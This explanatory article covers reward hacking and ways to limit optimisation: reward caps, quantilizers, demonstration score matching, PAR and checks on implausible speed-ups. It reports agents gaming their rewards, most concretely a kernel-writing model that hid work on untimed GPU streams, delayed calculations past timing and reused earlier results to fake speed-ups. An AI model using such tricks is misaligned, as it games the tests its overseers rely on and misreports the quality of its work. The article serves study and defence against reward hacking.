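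Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists some well-known examples of specification gaming. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept going in a small circle to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew long legs and fell over.

Rewards taken from the real world are proxies too. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's resting heart rate. Such an assistant could recommend a drug that slows the heart without making the user fitter. They propose letting the user's feedback adjust the reward, but an agent that gets good at pleasing or misleading its user can influence that feedback too.

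### A scoring error worth ten times the expert's result

Suppose an agent speeds up programs, the expert's result counts as 1, and a rare fault in the timer gives a reading of 10 for a program that is actually useless. One of four attempts happens to trigger the fault:

| True score | Measured score | GRPO advantage, no cap | Reward with a cap at 1 | GRPO advantage, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
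| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.66 | 0.6 | −1.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.56 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.51 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.58 |

Without a cap, training makes the useless program more likely and all three honest ones less likely, including the one that beat the expert. With the cap, the useless program gets no more reward than the two good ones. Its advantage is still positive, though, so the error still causes training to make it more likely.

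The benefit is clearer when an agent has to give something up to look for the fault. Suppose careful work always scores 1.2, while trying to trigger the fault gives a reading of 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise. Without a cap, trying to trigger the fault averages 2.0, and it would beat careful work at any success rate above 12%. With a cap at 1, it averages 0.2 while careful work scores 1, and it can match careful work only if it never fails. A cap at 2 would protect less well, since trying to trigger the fault would score higher on average at any success rate above 60%.

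### How high the cap should be

When a chatbot is trained with a reward model, the model's score often keeps rising while the quality of the answers, as judged by people or separate tests, eventually falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that don't train the model at all. One is best-of-n, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

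A small calculation shows why. Suppose the true scores of a model's answers follow a normal distribution around 1, the expert's level, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The scorer reads them correctly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless and gets a reading of 10. The model submits the answer with the highest reward, choosing at random among ties. Its average true score is then:

| Answers to choose from | No cap | Cap at 1 | Cap at 1.4 |
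|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 1.41 |

Without a cap, quality peaks at about 1.38 with around 50 answers and then collapses, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an error and the error is always selected. Both caps prevent the collapse, but the cap at the expert's level loses a lot of real quality, while the higher cap yields better quality than the uncapped peak.

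The higher cap works here because about 2% of genuine answers reach 1.4, over 20 times as many as the errors. At much higher scores, errors outnumber genuine answers. If an error does real damage, the cap should be lower. With a true score of −10 for each error, a cap of 1 gives an average of 1.14, while a cap of 1.4 gives 0.99 because 4% of the submitted answers are then errors. The right cap therefore depends on how common scoring errors are and how much harm they do. The expert's score is a reasonable cap only if it marks the limit of what people have checked.

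A designer can also limit the search instead of the reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* calls this hedging. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting that gives the highest true reward. In the example, that would mean stopping at about 50 answers.

### Quantilizers

The best-known theoretical proposal for limited optimisation is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over possible actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

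Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in the human-like distribution and $q$ for the share of that distribution that the agent draws from. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%. Restricting the choice to a tenth of the distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before, so in general

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let every action have a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

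$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the expected harm of sampling actions from the human-like distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If one human action in 1,000 triggers the timer's fault, a maximiser that knows about the fault triggers it every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer triggers it 1% of the time.

The same inequality also limits unusually good actions. If a human would play a brilliant move once in 10,000 games, a 0.1-quantilizer would play it at most once in 1,000, and it would never play a move that no human would play. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers give up benefits as well as risks. A quantilizer can still beat the average human, because it samples from the better part of human behavior. Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee if the model's answers are human-like, since keeping one of $n$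 answers makes any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely.

Carey splits the designer's real goal into an explicit reward $U$, which the agent can see, and an implicit part $I$, which it can't. If $I$ is never positive, the explicit reward can overrate an action but never underrate it. If the human demonstrations lose at most $k$ on average through $I$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U + I] \ge \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

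For example, with $k$ = 0.05, the average loss from hidden faults is at most 0.5 for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 5 for a 0.01-quantilizer. A more selective agent scores higher on the explicit reward but has a weaker guarantee on the real goal.

The bound relies on people demonstrating well. *When to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The bound also relies on the explicit reward never underrating an action by much. If the reward can underrate actions without limit, quantilization loses its advantage, and Carey shows that imitation is then the only strategy with any guarantee. If there is also a limit on how far the reward can overrate actions, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation. So the theory supports quantilizers when the reward overrates actions,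 as safety researchers fear, but not when it greatly underrates them, which is the error that troubles Silver and Sutton.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, although the real aim was to finish quickly. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, which teaches it to fall over. The third was Video Pinball, where an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human attempts.

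In all three tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learner exploited the bad reward, and the quantilizers did better. The most selective quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the human attempts in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. The guarantee may not hold for the trained quantilizers, because a quantilizer trained on the top slice of the data has fewer examples to learn from and only approximates the ideal distribution.

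Long tasks are another difficulty. If an agent makes ten decisions and picks from the top 10% each time, a particular sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be for a human, which makes the bound worthless. Taylor had already noted that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes, the standard model of acting over many steps, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. This removes a theoretical obstacle for small, fully described problems, but a language model's work is not of that kind.

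*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to best-of-n. It subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score $\hat r$ for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$:

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x, y),$$

where $\alpha$ is small for answers typical of the model and large for unusual ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a cap, this leaves a very high score alone if the answer looks ordinary. But it marks down an original answer along with a fraudulent one, at least until the penalty can tell them apart.

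### Matching the score of a human demonstration

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, go further than a cap. Their reward is highest when the agent's answer $y$ gets exactly the score of a human demonstration $y_d$ for the same prompt:

$$R_{\text{match}}(x, y) = -\big(R(x, y) - R(x, y_d)\big)^2$$

An agent learns to match the expert and no more if its reward is the negative squared difference between its score and the demonstration's. If the demonstration scores 4, answers that score 3 and 5 both earn −1. Uneven performance pushes an agent past the expert when the reward is capped, but not with this reward. If the agent's scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the demonstration scores $d$, the average reward is $-(\mu - d)^2 - \sigma^2$, which is highest when the agent scores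 $d$ every time.

Rita and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to complete positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. When the model simply maximised the score, it reached nearly the highest reward possible, but its reviews hardly resembled human writing, and another language model rated their naturalness close to 0. Training the model to match the demonstrations' scores instead avoided this problem. An ordinary KL penalty of the right strength also avoided it, and the model then got 0.94 for success and 0.73 for naturalness. However, the researchers had to try several strengths to find the right one, and their main claim is that matching needs no such search.

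The results on summarising Reddit posts are more mixed. Here the demonstrations were summaries that human annotators had preferred:

| | Score from the reward model | Length (tokens) | Success | Factuality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Maximising the score | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Matching the score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
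| Matching score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The last three columns are the judge's marks, out of 1.)

Maximising the score took the model well above the demonstrations' scores without visible damage, probably because the reward model was good, as Rita and colleagues suggest. Matching the human score therefore guarded against a failure that did not happen. Matching also produced summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations, because calibrating to a human's score makes an agent human-like only in what the score measures, and a much longer summary can get the same score. The length came down only when the researchers made the model match the demonstrations' length as well.

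A 2026 method called CALIF has a similar shape, although its reference is not a human. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) starts from a problem with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Training on the program's verdicts makes a model obey more often but write worse. CALIF adds a bonus that depends on how probable a reference model finds the answer, and pays it only between a lower and an upper bound. The results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model were:

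| Training | Constraints satisfied | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Program's verdicts only | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Bonus that keeps rising with probability | 36.78 | 1.91 |
| Bonus between two bounds (CALIF) | 28.78 | 4.01 |

Removing only the upper bound lowered quality from 4.01 to 3.51, fairly direct evidence that a ceiling can prevent over-optimisation. CALIF preserved writing quality but lost about two thirds of the improvement in following instructions.

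### A sigmoid centred on a reference answer

A gentler method is a soft cap. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* calls its version Preference as Reward (PAR). If the reward model gives the agent's answer a score of $r$ and a reference answer a score of $r_{\text{ref}}$, the training reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

By default, PAR averages this over ten reference answers, though one works about as well. The formula is the same logistic curve used for win rates, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the agent's answer to the reference. An answer scored one point above the reference gets a reward of 0.73. If a scoring error puts that answer ten points above, it gets 0.99995, so the error adds 0.27 to the reward instead of nine.

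The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO and compared PAR with several other ways of taming the reward. The reward model agreed with human preferences on only about 70% of pairs, so it left plenty of errors to exploit. After one pass through the data, another language model judged the results:

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model (AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length) | MT-Bench score |
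|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation from its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score scaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model, and training on the clipped score was no better, probably because the cap followed the running mean. As the agent found ways to inflate its scores, the mean rose and the cap rose with it, so inflated scores were still rewarded. A moving reference can keep an agent learning after it passes the expert, but with an unreliable scorer it can also remove the protection that a fixed cap provides.

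In a separate test over two passes through the data, capping the raw score at a fixed maximum also reduced the damage, as did a stronger KL penalty.

The same team repeated the comparison between PAR and the raw score on a second dataset with four base models. With the raw score, the 2-billion-parameter model began to worsen after about 10,000 steps, and the win rates of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter Llama collapsed. PAR remained stable on all three. Both rewards worked on Qwen3-4B-Base, the fourth model. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers and preferred the PAR model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

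PAR made less difference under GRPO. The researchers attribute this to PPO's second network, which large rewards can destabilise and which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason, since it weakens any soft cap.

PAR also did little to raise the quality of the best model saved during training. With the raw score, the model often improved before it got worse, so stopping at the right moment would have given a result about as good. PAR helps by keeping the model good for longer, so the timing matters less.

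The reference answers came from the starting model, so this sigmoid begins to flatten soon after the agent improves on that model. Centring it on an expert's answer would raise the limit but make early learning harder. An agent five points below the expert would start where the slope is 0.007 instead of 0.25. The study tried a similar change, using a steeper sigmoid centred three points higher. The model learned slowly at first and then started to exploit the reward anyway.

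### Speed-ups too good to be true

When a program measures the outcome, people can check an implausible score instead of capping it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model on the 250 KernelBench tasks and used the speed-up over the PyTorch version as the reward. To measure this reliably, they ran both programs on a dedicated GPU for 30 minutes per kernel, randomizing the order. They split the readings into seven groups, threw out the result if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise used the median of the group averages.

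Even so, false speed-ups occasionally got through. Whenever a kernel's speed-up was above 3×, or more than twice the previous best, the team measured it again on another GPU of the same type. They accepted the result only if the second measurement was within 10% of the first.

This catches a fluke on one machine but not a fault in the test, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result on every machine. The team ran into that problem early on. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time, and KernelBench timed only the main one. The model learned to put work on other streams, so the clock stopped before the work had finished. Of the 250 generated programs, 82 used this trick, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18×, but those 82 were no faster than before. The fix was to make the clock wait for every stream.

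The model found other loopholes. Some programs delayed the calculation until the correctness test, after timing had stopped. GitHub users spotted this trick. Others made the problem smaller or reused results from earlier runs. Li and colleagues responded by adding a second language model that inspects the code after any large jump in reward, using a growing database of known tricks. They also clipped each reward after normalising it, to limit how far one result could move the policy. They set the limit at 1.5 because they considered a 1.5× speed-up over PyTorch already significant. This seems to confuse two units, since a normalised reward of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the speed-up.

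A cap would not have solved the timing problem. The trick worked reliably, so with a cap at 3× it could still have earned a reward of up to 3, while the typical honest kernel fell well short of a 3× speed-up. In the final results, the average speed-up was 3.12×, but the median was only 1.42×. A cap at 1× would have removed the advantage of cheating over an honest kernel that matches PyTorch, but also any reason to write a faster one.

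Some very large speed-ups were also genuine. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version does the full multiplication, including the zeros. The trained model's version only scales each row, and it is 64 times as fast. A rule that rejected any speed-up above 3× would have rejected this one, although a second look at the code shows within a minute that it is genuine.

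### Objections to a cap

An agent with a capped reward can still become more capable through other tasks, and nothing in the capped reward prevents it from using that ability later. This is a serious objection for people who hope a cap will keep an agent from becoming dangerously capable, but acceptable to those who distrust the scorer and only want to stop training from rewarding errors. MIRI also discusses the risk that any agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to achieve it. A quantilizer may avoid this, but only if the human-like distribution makes building a maximiser very unlikely.

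An agent can also cheat to *reach* the cap. Suppose honest work reaches the expert's level 60% of the time and earns nothing otherwise, while a cheat works 90% of the time. With a cap at 1, cheating earns 0.9 on average and honest work earns 0.6. Lowering the cap to a level that honest work reaches 95% of the time makes honest work the better choice, but an agent at that level already earns nearly the maximum reward. Caps discourage cheating best on tasks that an agent can already do, so a designer who caps a hard task still needs to find and close the loopholes.

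A cap can also give up real gains. In tests of methods that steer a model while it writes, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a hard cap reduced exploitation of the reward but treated excellent answers the same as acceptable ones, and sometimes led to worse results than no cap. The paper proposes choosing a separate threshold for each prompt and reports better results. Another option is to raise the cap whenever people have checked the scorer at a higher level. This keeps the protection and recovers some of the gains, but it takes human effort every time, and checking essays or research plans may be harder than writing them.

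Competition can also discourage companies from capping reward. A company that caps its kernel-writing agent at the expert's speed will sell slower code than a rival that doesn't. A chatbot developer, however, has its own reasons to limit the reward, because training on the raw score in the PAR experiments produced a model that almost nobody would choose over the one it started from. A voluntary cap is much less likely to last where the uncapped reward produces a better product and the risk falls mainly on other people.
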